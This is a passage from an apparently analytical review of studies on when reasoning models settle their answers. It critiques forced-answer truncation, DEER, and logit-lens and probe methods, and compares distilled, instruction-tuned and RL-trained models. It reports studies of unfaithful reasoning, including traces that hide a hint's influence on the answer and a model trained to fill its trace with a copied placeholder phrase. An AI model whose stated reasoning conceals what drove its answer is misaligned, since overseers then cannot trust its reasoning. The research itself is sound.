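The researchers then searched for any rule of this type that works. They generated 3,520 rules by varying the number of recent answers to compare, the share that had to match, the spacing of the cuts, the minimum length of the reasoning, and whether to ignore hedged or oddly formatted answers. They had set three standards in advance. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point and required a saving of at least 10% of tokens, with some saving in at least 80% of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. The loosest allowed accuracy to fall by 3.5 points but required a 30% saving.

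No rule met any of the standards on the problems set aside for choosing a rule. Only 40 rules kept the loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of tokens. CertaIndex's single-trace rule lost 56 to 70 points at its default setting.

The result is less absolute than "none of 3,520" suggests. Each of the 18 combinations counted equally, although some contained only six or eight problems. When the researchers weighted every problem equally, the best rule within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. On the training problems, 478 rules met the strictest standard, and 364 of those also met it on the test problems. So rules based on agreement can work on a particular set of problems, but it is difficult to choose one in advance and rely on it elsewhere.

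One rule of a different kind did pass. DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, considers stopping only when the model is about to change direction, typically at the word "Wait". It replaces that word with a request for the final answer and measures how confident the model is in the trial answer it gives. If the trial answer has n tokens, the confidence is

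C = (1/n) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where pₜ is the highest probability the model gives to any token at position t. If C is above a threshold, DEER closes the thinking block and the model answers. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and the reasoning continues from where it was. With two tokens at 0.98 and 0.90, for example, C is 0.94, so the model would go on reasoning under a threshold of 0.95.

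In Mo and colleagues' tests, DEER saved 28.2% of tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy, which met all three standards. They write in one sentence of their appendix that DEER failed the strictest standard, but it passed in their results. They also varied the timing and the measure separately. The table gives the largest saving that lost no more than one point of accuracy.

| What the rule measures | At fixed intervals | Where the model changes direction |
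|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence in one answer | 13.9% | 28.3% |

DEER's trial answer is itself a forced answer, so its success limits the objection. A forced answer can be informative if the researcher also looks at the probability the model gives it. This favours confidence trajectories over curves that record only whether answers match. But the confidence has to be very high, since the thresholds that passed were between 0.97 and 0.995, and at 0.90 DEER lost more than 11 points.

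According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), the Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, which makes their confidence less reliable. On MATH-500, a rule based on confidence alone was less accurate than one that checked whether the model closed the thinking block by itself after giving a trial answer. To pass that check, the model must treat its reasoning as finished as well as give an answer.

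All of Mo and colleagues' problems come from competition mathematics, where a model stopped partway through a calculation may have no sensible answer to give. The cue may distort answers less on other tasks. A forecasting model given news articles can name a plausible candidate straight away, so its early answers are less likely to be placeholders. Sarfati and colleagues call forced answering a "near-exact proxy" for the answer and confidence their forecasting model commits to, but 67% agreement is too low to justify that description.

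### Free continuation

Mo and colleagues show that forced answers can look settled while the reasoning is unfinished. Wang and Zhu argue that a forced answer can also look wrong when the model already has the right one, which they call the detection–extraction gap.

They tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with thinking switched on and off, and gpt-oss-120b. They cut each trace at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each cut, they first added "Therefore, the final answer is" with the start of an answer box, and recorded the forced answer. Then, from the same cut, they let the model continue freely eight times without the cue. They counted an answer as recoverable if enough of the eight continuations were correct, which for the thinking models meant at least six.

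With 10% of the trace, the 32-billion-parameter model with thinking on gave correct forced answers to 34% of the MATH-500 problems. For free continuation, the main text reports that 70% of problems were recoverable, while a table comparing benchmarks gives 75% and a diagram of the method gives 82%. A separate test on 100 problems gives 80%, against 35% for forced answers. The free-continuation figures may differ partly because some are the share of recoverable problems and others the average share of correct continuations, and because some cover all problems and others only those the model can solve. The gap between forced answers and free continuation is at least 36 points on any of these figures.

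According to the abstract, forcing fails on 42% of the recoverable problems. This seems to use the wrong denominator, because the 208 failures are 42% of all 500 problems. If 70% of the problems were recoverable, forcing failed on 59% of those.

Two examples show how forced answering fails. One problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight free continuations were correct, but the forced answer was 50, and its sign stayed wrong through 80% of the trace. The other problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The successive values of f are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. All eight free continuations reached 256, but the forced answer was 4. Wang and Zhu describe 4 as the result of the first step, though it is the result of the second. Either way, the model gave an intermediate value when cued for the final one, as in many of Mo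 and colleagues' cases.

#### The total-variation bound

Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to the cue, which they say pushes the model away from the text it would normally write. They express this with total-variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A

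Let P be the distribution of answers from free continuation and Q the distribution from forced answering. Their result is that

P(correct) − Q(correct) ≤ d(P, Q)

The bound holds because "the answer is correct" is one of the events A, and the largest difference over all events is at least the difference for this one. If free continuation is right 88% of the time and forced answering is right 34% of the time, the two distributions are at least 0.54 apart. For the same model, Wang and Zhu report lower bounds of 0.54 at 10% of the trace, 0.09 at 50% and 0.05 at 70%.

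The inequality is correct, but it would hold for any two ways of getting an answer, such as a student answering at once and the same student answering after an hour's work. It therefore can't show whether the cue hides an answer the model already has or the free continuation works out a new one. The shrinking gap, which the researchers count as a successful prediction of their account, would also appear if the model needed to do more of the calculation.

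Their comparison of five cues gives more direct evidence that wording matters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 10% of the trace, on 100 problems per model.

| Cue | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer box, original wording | 35 | 27 | 26 |
| Answer box, natural wording | 41 | 28 | 23 |
| Answer box, soft wording | 35 | 29 | 18 |
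| "Final answer:" | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Bare number | 5 | 22 | 0 |
| No cue, free continuation | 80 | 78 | 94 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, changing the cue raised accuracy from 5% to 41%. Accuracy near the start of a truncation curve therefore depends partly on the cue's wording, which makes comparisons between studies with different cues unreliable. But no cue came close to the accuracy the model reached when it could continue freely, so poor phrasing alone does not explain the gap.

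#### Whether the model already had the answer

One objection to Wang and Zhu is that a free continuation is itself more reasoning. If the model solves the problem while writing the continuation, its success shows that it could solve the problem from that point, not that it already had the answer.

Their own control experiments support this reply. After a cut at 10%, the free continuations from the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original traces. The model was doing about as much work as before, rather than quickly stating an answer it had ready.

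The opening of the trace also added very little to accuracy. On the MATH-500 problems that the model could solve, it was correct 89.0% of the time when it continued from the first 10% of a trace, and 87.6% when it started from nothing. In a smaller test on 50 problems, 90% of continuations were correct even from the first 2% of the trace, about 60 tokens, which is barely enough to restate the question.

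Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the opening's tokens with random ones. This lowered accuracy after a cut at 10% only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. A simpler explanation is that the model hardly needed the opening and could solve the problem from the question alone.

They answer that partial traces do make a difference, because early stopping with free continuations beat a majority vote over eight fresh traces by 13 points on MATH-500. But the vote scored 71.8% in that comparison, while a single full trace from the same model scored 82%. A majority vote should not normally do so much worse than one attempt, and elsewhere the paper reports that the two methods were within two points of each other. The comparison is too inconsistent to establish whether partial traces make a difference.

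The evidence is a little better on harder questions and later in the trace. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b was correct 78.3% of the time from scratch, 81.7% after 10% of the trace and 87.1% after 50%. By halfway, the model had evidently written something useful, but it had not necessarily finished working out its answer.

An outcome can be predictable before anything has produced it. A working calculator will show 391 for 17 × 23 every time, but it doesn't contain 391 before someone presses the equals key. Similarly, eight correct continuations out of eight show that the model reliably reaches the same answer, but not that it had already settled on that answer when it was cut short. Wang and Zhu's finding that 52–88% of tokens come after the answer is recoverable is therefore much better evidence of how easily these models solve the problems than of when they decide on their answers. Wang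 and Zhu accept part of this when they define their measure, calling it "a behavioral recoverability metric, not a claim about internal states", although the paper's title says that models know the answer.

Limiting the length of the free continuation would help to separate the two possibilities. If the model reaches the answer within 20 tokens, it probably had most of the answer already, which is unlikely if it needs 2,000.

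### Reasoning that continues after the cue

The difference between forced answering and free continuation also depends on whether the cue stops the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that closes the thinking block partway through traces from four reasoning models, then let the models write their replies. Sometimes the model carried on reasoning and later wrote a second closing marker. This never happened when the model had closed the block itself.

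They chose where to cut with two stopping rules. One was DEER, and the other forced an answer every 256 tokens and stopped after three matching answers. They also tried an empty thinking block. The table shows how often a second marker appeared, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Cut chosen by DEER (%) | Cut chosen by matching answers (%) | Empty thinking block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
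| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 | 60.3 |

The two 14-billion-parameter models differ widely, so size is not the only factor. The amount of reasoning removed also matters. When DEER stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, a second marker was rare if the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace, but appeared about 40% of the time if it removed more than nine tenths. DEER made these cuts where the model already looked confident or consistent. A truncation curve also includes cuts where it doesn't, and the rates there could well be higher.

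The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning. It contained nearly all the uses of "Wait" and often ended with a boxed answer, as a normal trace does. Across 168 of these cases, its length correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens the cut had removed. The model seems to have been making up for the missing reasoning.

A model with a low rate in the table may still have continued reasoning. With an empty thinking block, Qwen3-14B never wrote a second marker, but its replies averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after full reasoning. It probably moved its reasoning into the reply, and a researcher who checks only for the second marker would miss this.

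Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were paying too little attention to the inserted marker. Attention scores control how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. The researchers added a constant to the marker's score while the model wrote its reply, which cut the rate under DEER from 16.3% to 3.8% in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Raising the score of the token just before the marker made the problem worse, so the effect was specific to the marker. The effect was weaker in QwQ-32B, where the researchers suspect a habit learned in training.

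Stopping the extra reasoning also lowered accuracy in the affected traces, from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500 and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K. The continued reasoning had therefore been producing some of the correct answers. A truncation study that allows such reasoning will credit the partial trace with answers the model worked out after the cut.

Rewording the cue worked too. The next table gives results for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at the points DEER chose.

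| What follows the cut | Second marker (%) | Average reply (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing marker only | 16.3 | 1,252 | 73.3 |
| Two closing markers | 4.4 | 761 | 73.3 |
| A sentence announcing the final answer, then the marker | 0.1 | 444 | 74.6 |
| The marker, then an answer box | 1.6 | 136 | 74.2 |
| The marker, a "Final Answer" heading and an answer box | 5.2 | 118 | 73.6 |
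| The marker, with a ban on writing it again | 0.0 | 2,189 | 69.4 |

The announcement reads, "Based on the reasoning up until now, I will now present my final answer." It almost eliminated the second marker but left room for a reply of several hundred tokens. The answer box left much less room, with replies averaging only three tokens on GPQA Diamond. Banning the second marker removed the symptom, but the model went on writing at greater length.

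Many truncation studies, including that of Datta and colleagues, avoid the problem because they do not let the model write freely after the marker. But a cue that leaves no room for reasoning is also the most likely to produce a placeholder or an intermediate value. A looser cue may let the model finish its calculation, and then the answer no longer shows what the model had reached at the cut. No wording removes this conflict entirely, so the safest design is to report results from both a strict cue and a free continuation of known length.

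### The reply from early settling

This objection can also support the view that models settle early. If cues sometimes fail to draw out an answer the model already has, forced answers make the model seem to settle later than it does. Probes, which read the model's activations without adding a cue, provide some evidence for this. In the smaller distilled models in *Reasoning Theater*, for instance, the probe's accuracy rose during the trace while the accuracy of forced answers barely changed.

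This is a fair reply to the claim that a late-rising curve proves the model was undecided. It is less effective against Mo and colleagues' cases, in which the forced answer was stable and later reasoning changed it. A probe trained to predict the final answer may also detect where the reasoning is heading before the model gets there. In the trace about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that the model later rejected. Finding an answer earlier with a probe therefore shows that information about it is present earlier, but the model may still change its answer.

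## Do instruction-tuned, reinforcement-learned and distilled models differ?

A model's training may affect how well it answers when it has to stop reasoning early. Instruction-tuned models often answer questions directly, while distilled models have learned from examples in which a long reasoning trace comes before the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that reasoning changed the initial answer in 65% of cases for distilled models, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reinforcement-learned models.

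They conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their traces and that the other models depend on theirs much less. But their accuracy figures could also mean that the distilled models respond badly to being asked for an answer straight away.

### Eight models and nine sets of questions

The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion), two reinforcement-learned models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and three distilled R1 models of the same sizes as the instruction-tuned ones. All the questions were multiple-choice and came from five collections, most of which the researchers chose because earlier work had found that reasoning barely improved accuracy on them.

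CSQA tests common sense, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. MuSR has three sets of puzzles based on stories. Three more sets come from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the four largest models before and after reasoning.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
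|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 87 → 86 | 85 → 84 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
| StrategyQA | 69 → 78 | 71 → 78 | 73 → 81 | 47 → 78 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 58 → 56 | 55 → 72 | 61 → 75 | 22 → 89 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 64 → 64 | 61 → 66 | 65 → 71 | 61 → 69 |
| MuSR, object placement | 53 → 56 | 47 → 54 | 46 → 50 | 53 → 54 |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 32 → 89 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 85 → 83 | 85 → 91 | 86 → 92 | 79 → 85 |
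| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 86 → 89 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
| GPQA | 36 → 47 | 42 → 63 | 40 → 64 | 38 → 61 |

The instruction-tuned and reinforcement-learned models changed their answers about equally often, but reasoning improved accuracy much more in the reinforcement-learned models. Averaged over the nine sets, it raised their accuracy by about 14 points. The gain was less than one point in the three instruction-tuned models, where helpful and harmful changes almost cancelled out. If the 24% rate of changed answers is an average over the same sets, more than half of the reinforcement-learned models' changes must have replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

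Nearly half of that gain comes from the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, which are logic puzzles. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on them rose from 32% to 89%, so at least 57% of its answers changed. On CSQA, where it was right 85% of the time before reasoning, its accuracy hardly changed. The low average rate of change therefore combines questions the models could answer immediately with a few whose answers depended mostly on the trace, as the difficulty explanation predicts.

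The confidence trajectories also differed. They were flat in the instruction-tuned models on most tasks but moved more on GPQA, often without improving the answer. In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer clearly rose, often in one sharp jump near the end of the trace and frequently at the last step. Qwen3-32B mostly resembled the instruction-tuned models, except on GPQA. QwQ-32B's probabilities shifted more, even when its answer stayed the same.

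Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that the distilled models needed the entire trace, but it shows only that the models, when prompted for an answer, did not give their final one until late in the trace. The last step of a trace usually states the conclusion, so a model that can only copy an answer from its own text would show the same jump.

### Whether distilled models start out unsure

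The 32-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 76% accuracy after reasoning, about the same as the two reinforcement-learned models, which averaged 76% and 78%. Before reasoning, it averaged 49%, while they averaged 63% and 64%. Almost all of that gap comes from three datasets.

On CSQA, which has five options, its immediate answers were right 19% of the time. They were right 47% of the time on StrategyQA, which has two options, and 22% of the time on MuSR's team allocation puzzles, which have three. Random guessing would have done as well or better on all three sets. On the other six, its immediate answers were about as accurate as those of the reinforcement-learned models.

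One CSQA question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the options include a bank and a library. A model that immediately answers 86% of LSAT reading comprehension questions correctly presumably doesn't need a long trace to choose the bank. More likely, the prompt for an immediate answer failed to elicit correct answers that the model could have given on these three sets without a long trace.

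When answering immediately, the two smaller distilled models scored at or near chance on all nine sets, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 82% of CSQA questions right. If a model's immediate answers are random guesses, reasoning will appear to change about 80% of its answers on questions with five options and 50% on questions with two. Guessing alone would therefore produce an average of roughly 70% over these nine sets, close to the 65% reported for distilled models.

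Lewis-Lim and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that distilled models start out more uncertain. They measured this by the normalised entropy of the model's initial probabilities over the k options:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) ÷ ln k

H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all the options are equally likely. The table gives the averages.

| Collection | Instruction-tuned | Reinforcement-learned | Distilled |
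|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| LSAT | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| MuSR | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| StrategyQA | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

Four of the five collections fit their explanation, but StrategyQA does not. There, the distilled models were typically surer of their immediate answers than the reinforcement-learned models, but were right only 47% or 48% of the time, compared with 71% to 73%. With two options, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to an 80–20 split and 0.46 to about 90–10.

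Fairly confident answers were no better than guesses, and uncertainty can't explain that. A habit of favouring the same option whatever the question could explain it, as it did for the weak Pythia models in Bentham and colleagues' tests. This explanation is inferred from the averages, and individual questions varied a lot around them. Shuffling the options, as Bentham and colleagues did, would test it.

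### Hints that change the answer

To test whether a trace that influences the answer also describes the reasons for it, the researchers added hints to CSQA and GPQA questions. Each hint suggested a randomly chosen option, either as a Stanford professor's opinion or in the answer field of metadata that looked hidden. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested option, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the trace acknowledged using the hint rather than only mentioning it.

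The next table shows how often the reasoning trace acknowledged a hint that changed the model's answer, corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. Each range covers the models in that row on both question sets.

| Kind of model | Metadata hint | Professor hint |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.11 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 0.33–0.72 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Distilled, 7 and 8 billion parameters | 0.00–0.07 | 0.34–0.51 |
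| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 0.17–0.41 | 0.33–0.43 |

Reasoning changed the answers of instruction-tuned and reinforcement-learned models equally often, but the use of a hint was often disclosed in the reinforcement-learned models' traces and almost never in the instruction-tuned models'. How often reasoning changes a model's answer is therefore a poor guide to how openly its traces disclose what influenced it.

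The researchers then examined the confidence trajectories for these cases. They had expected a flat trajectory when the trace left out the hint's influence, because the hint would have fixed the answer before the reasoning began. In the reinforcement-learned models, the probability of the hinted answer was high from the start and stayed there. But the trajectory was just as flat when the trace acknowledged that influence. QwQ-32B's traces on GPQA, for example, could accurately state the reason for an answer without changing the answer at all.

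In the two smaller distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer started low and rose over the trace, whether or not the trace acknowledged the hint. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that a trace can guide a model to an answer while leaving out an important reason for it.

That conclusion depends on the low starting point, and only these two models gave immediate answers near chance on every set. The hint may already have determined the answer, even if the model couldn't give it when forced to answer immediately. The finding about reinforcement-learned models doesn't have this problem, because their immediate answers were good.

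### Reading the layers instead of forcing an answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares distilled and instruction-tuned models without using an answering cue. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities for the next token. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies that conversion to earlier layers too, to measure the probability of the correct answer at the end of each step in the trace.

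They counted the model as internally committed if this probability was above 0.3. Separately, they checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Their alignment score is the share of steps on which both conditions hold or neither does. A low score means that the answer appeared in the text and in the internal readout at different times.

The score differs from answer agreement in that it tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own final answer, and it doesn't show how late the answer settled. A trace therefore gets a perfect score if neither the text nor the readout ever reaches the correct answer. A model whose text and readout both reach the answer at the first step also scores the same as one in which both reach it at the last.

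The study compared Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with R1-distilled versions at three sizes, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. For each pair, the last column leaves out the benchmark on which the two models differed most.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5-Instruct | R1-distilled | Difference | Difference without one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
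| 7 billion | 0.724 | 0.719 | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| 14 billion | 0.501 | 0.557 | +0.056 | +0.001 |
| 32 billion | 0.663 | 0.557 | −0.106 | −0.012 |

Distillation had no consistent effect. The score rose at 14 billion parameters because of a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them. It fell at 32 billion almost entirely because of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the score dropped from 0.897 to 0.231. But the MMLU-Pro results look unreliable. Four of the study's nine models scored about 0.9 on it and the other five scored between 0.13 and 0.25, with no clear relation to size or training. A quirk in how the researchers detected answers could produce this split.

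In the largest pair, the types of mismatch changed more than the scores. Steps on which the internal readout barely moved, often after the model seemed to have settled on an answer, made up 57.6% of mismatches in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 37.4% in the distilled version. Confident disagreements between the readout and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. The categories overlap, and the mix changed much less at 7 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about distillation in general.

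These results seem hard to reconcile with the 65% and 25% from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, possibly because the logit lens doesn't require the model to answer on cue, so a distilled model's poor response to the cue can't affect the logit lens results. But the studies used mostly different questions and measured different things, so comparing them can't establish this explanation. The gap between probes and forced answers on distilled models in *Reasoning Theater* supports it more directly.

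### One model before and after reinforcement learning

Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The two reinforcement-learned models in the first study both came from the Qwen team, and Scalena and colleagues found that reasoning models from different families reach their answers at very different points. The clearest test is to measure the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

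Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They started with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and trained it on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Before and after training, they cut its traces at every token and computed

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, and pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. CIR (causal importance of reasoning) is similar to the AOC but uses probabilities instead of matching answers. A flat curve gives a CIR near 0.

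CIR fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues say that where CIR was close to 0, the model's answer was effectively settled before the trace began. Another of their experiments favours a simpler explanation, that the trace added little on such puzzles. They trained copies of the model to answer without a trace. On puzzles where CIR was low and an outside model couldn't recover the answer from the trace either, the two versions scored within about 5 points of each other on average. On the other puzzles, the version that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

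Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to solve the first group of puzzles without writing anything down, so its trace no longer mattered. In one extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B learned to fill its trace for a number puzzle with "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the instructions.

The same training had the opposite effect on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Reinforcement learning can therefore flatten the curve or make it rise later, probably depending on whether the model can learn to do the task internally. This would also explain why Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B changed so few answers on common-sense questions and so many on logic puzzles.

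A higher CIR is not always an improvement. Yu and colleagues found that adding it to the reward made traces more concrete without lowering accuracy. But *CRoS* (2026) reports that models trained this way wrote 316 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 when rewarded only for correct answers. The share of informative steps fell from 52% to 31%. The researchers suspect that the models learned to make cuts more damaging, not to use their reasoning better.

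#### Addition, checkpoint by checkpoint

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares published checkpoints of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken first after training on example responses, then after training on preferences between responses, and finally after reinforcement learning. In one test on 100 addition problems, the first checkpoint was right 99% of the time with no reasoning, 19% after two thirds of its reasoning trace, and 89% with the whole trace. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 98%, 17% and 95%.

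The curve is U-shaped at every checkpoint, so reinforcement learning did not create the shape. The model can add the numbers immediately, but two thirds of the way through, the text contains many partial sums, and the model seems to respond to the cue with one of those instead of the total. The curve would look flat if only its two ends were compared, and late-rising if measurement began partway along.

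Reinforcement learning improved the traces more than it changed how the model used them. Every checkpoint could benefit from a better trace, whichever checkpoint had written it. The first checkpoint's accuracy rose from 89% to 96% when it received complete traces from the final one. The final checkpoint was 95% accurate with its own traces and 91% with those from the first.

The study also shows that reasoning can change an answer the model could already give at the start. On ten problems, both checkpoints answered correctly without reasoning, but the first checkpoint's trace ended in a wrong answer. Given that trace, the first checkpoint repeated the mistake all ten times and the final checkpoint seven times. The final checkpoint may be slightly less likely to follow a mistaken trace, but ten problems are too few to tell, and the traces came from the first checkpoint.

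#### How checking gets reinforced

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen the part of the trace that follows the answer, even though a reward that ignores length doesn't by itself favour padding. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) suggest that the cause is how training assigns credit. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, applies each response's score to every token in it, so a needless check in a correct response gets the same credit as the calculation.

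This encourages checking only if correct responses already contain more of it than wrong ones. Early in training they did, repeating their answers slightly more often than wrong responses to the same questions. Wei and colleagues argue that training then amplifies the difference. As they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the correct answer first appeared. They didn't adjust the word counts for length, so some of the increase may come from longer traces.

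A truncation curve gets flatter when a model writes more after settling on its answer, even if it reaches the answer no sooner. For example, an answer that settles at step 10 of a 20-step trace is settled halfway through, but if training adds 20 steps of checking to the end, the same answer is settled a quarter of the way through. Researchers who compare models before and after reinforcement learning should therefore report the number of steps or tokens before the settling point as well as the percentage of the trace.

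### What distilled models learn from copied traces

Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that training data explains why distilled models depend on their traces. These models learned from R1's worked procedures and may have learned to apply such procedures to questions that other models answer from memory. Because they had no later training on human feedback, their traces may also serve mainly as a way to reason.

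Yu and colleagues partly tested the first idea on eight puzzles where reinforcement learning had left CIR near 0. They first trained the model to imitate traces from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, leaving out the final answers, and then applied reinforcement learning as before. CIR ended at about 0.05 without the imitation stage, 0.18 to 0.28 with 2 or 8 traces, and about 0.4 with 64 or 512. In the runs with more traces, accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

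Training a model to copy good traces can therefore make it depend more on its own traces, even when reinforcement learning follows. This supports the training-data explanation. So does Zhai and colleagues' finding that the only distilled model they tested had the lowest redundancy when answering from its own traces, although that model's training differed in other ways too. But neither result explains why a distilled model would drop to chance on common-sense questions, since learning to use a trace shouldn't by itself stop a model from answering without one.

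The models may differ here because some have had more training in answering immediately. The Qwen3 models have had such training, since they can run with thinking on or off, as they did in Wang and Zhu's tests. The distilled models learned mainly from responses with a reasoning trace, so when they have to answer immediately, the option letter they give may not reflect what they have learned. No study has tested this explanation directly.

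QwQ-32B's results count against the idea that practice at answering without reasoning fully explains the differences between models. In Koh and colleagues' tests, it often went back to reasoning when given an empty thinking block, which suggests that it lacked this practice. Yet when Lewis-Lim and colleagues made it choose an option immediately, it did as well as Qwen3-32B. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model also did well on six of the nine sets, so lack of practice would have to affect some kinds of question much more than others.

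Models that aren't distilled can also give poor immediate answers. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, when made to answer a competition problem without reasoning, consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25. The correct answer was 211. But that problem is too long for most models to solve without writing out their reasoning, so R1's failure is much easier to explain than a distilled model's failure on CSQA.

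The Olmo 3 checkpoints can be used to test the effect of practice. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the instruction-tuned branch starts from a checkpoint that had already learned to write long reasoning traces, and its developers then trained it on about 2.2 million examples without them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that this stage made the model's explanations less useful for predicting its behaviour, though they became more useful again during later training.

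A researcher could make the checkpoints from before and after that stage answer CSQA questions immediately. If the earlier checkpoint scores near chance and the later one does not, distilled models probably change so many answers because they have had little practice at answering immediately. The new examples would also have taught the model other things, so the researcher should check that its accuracy with a full trace stayed about the same.

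## Does reasoning after the answer settles still do any work?

Researchers can find a settling point only after a trace is finished, because they compare each forced answer with the final one. Finding that an answer settled a third of the way through does not show that the model could safely have stopped there, since nobody knew at that point whether the remaining reasoning would change the answer. *TERMINATOR* (2026) marks this distinction with the term "hindsight-optimal reasoning length", meaning the earliest point at which a finished trace has reached its final answer.

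Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, make the second claim exact. At some point in a trace, let π be the probability that an answer forced now is correct, and Φ the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. Then

expected gain in accuracy from stopping now = π − Φ

Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but an answer forced now would have a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first trace and lower it by 25 on the second. A probe that predicts only whether a trace will end correctly can't be used to distinguish these cases. Checking whether several forced answers in a row match doesn't measure either probability.

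To measure how often further reasoning turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the researchers forced answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B every 512 tokens on MATH-500. In 379 traces, at least one forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens was correct. They sampled four new continuations from the first such point in each trace, and 3.6% of these ended in a wrong answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, new continuations kept the correct answer only 48% of the time, versus 98% at the other points. At those 12 points, whether the answer would look settled in hindsight depended largely on which continuation the model happened to write.

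### Concise-9B

Lorup tested both claims on the same traces, with Qwen3.5-9B as the base model. The hard set had 1,276 problems from competitions, the harder part of MATH and graduate-level subjects. The confirmation set had 2,275 problems in mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and code. Lorup forced an answer every 2,048 tokens to find where each trace's answer settled. The table gives average tokens per trace, along with results for Concise-9B, the version retrained to reason more briefly.

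| Problem set | Model | Tokens before settling | Tokens after settling | Share after settling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Qwen3.5-9B | 7,379 | 8,677 | 54 |
| Hard | Concise-9B | 6,349 | 4,403 | 41 |
| Confirmation | Qwen3.5-9B | 3,880 | 6,849 | 64 |
| Confirmation | Concise-9B | 3,521 | 3,293 | 48 |

Stopping every trace at its settling point would, by definition, leave every answer unchanged. Lorup compared this with two rules that a model could follow in practice, one that stops once two successive forced answers agree and one that stops once three agree. Token use includes the tokens needed to force answers and is expressed as a percentage of the tokens in the same model's full traces.

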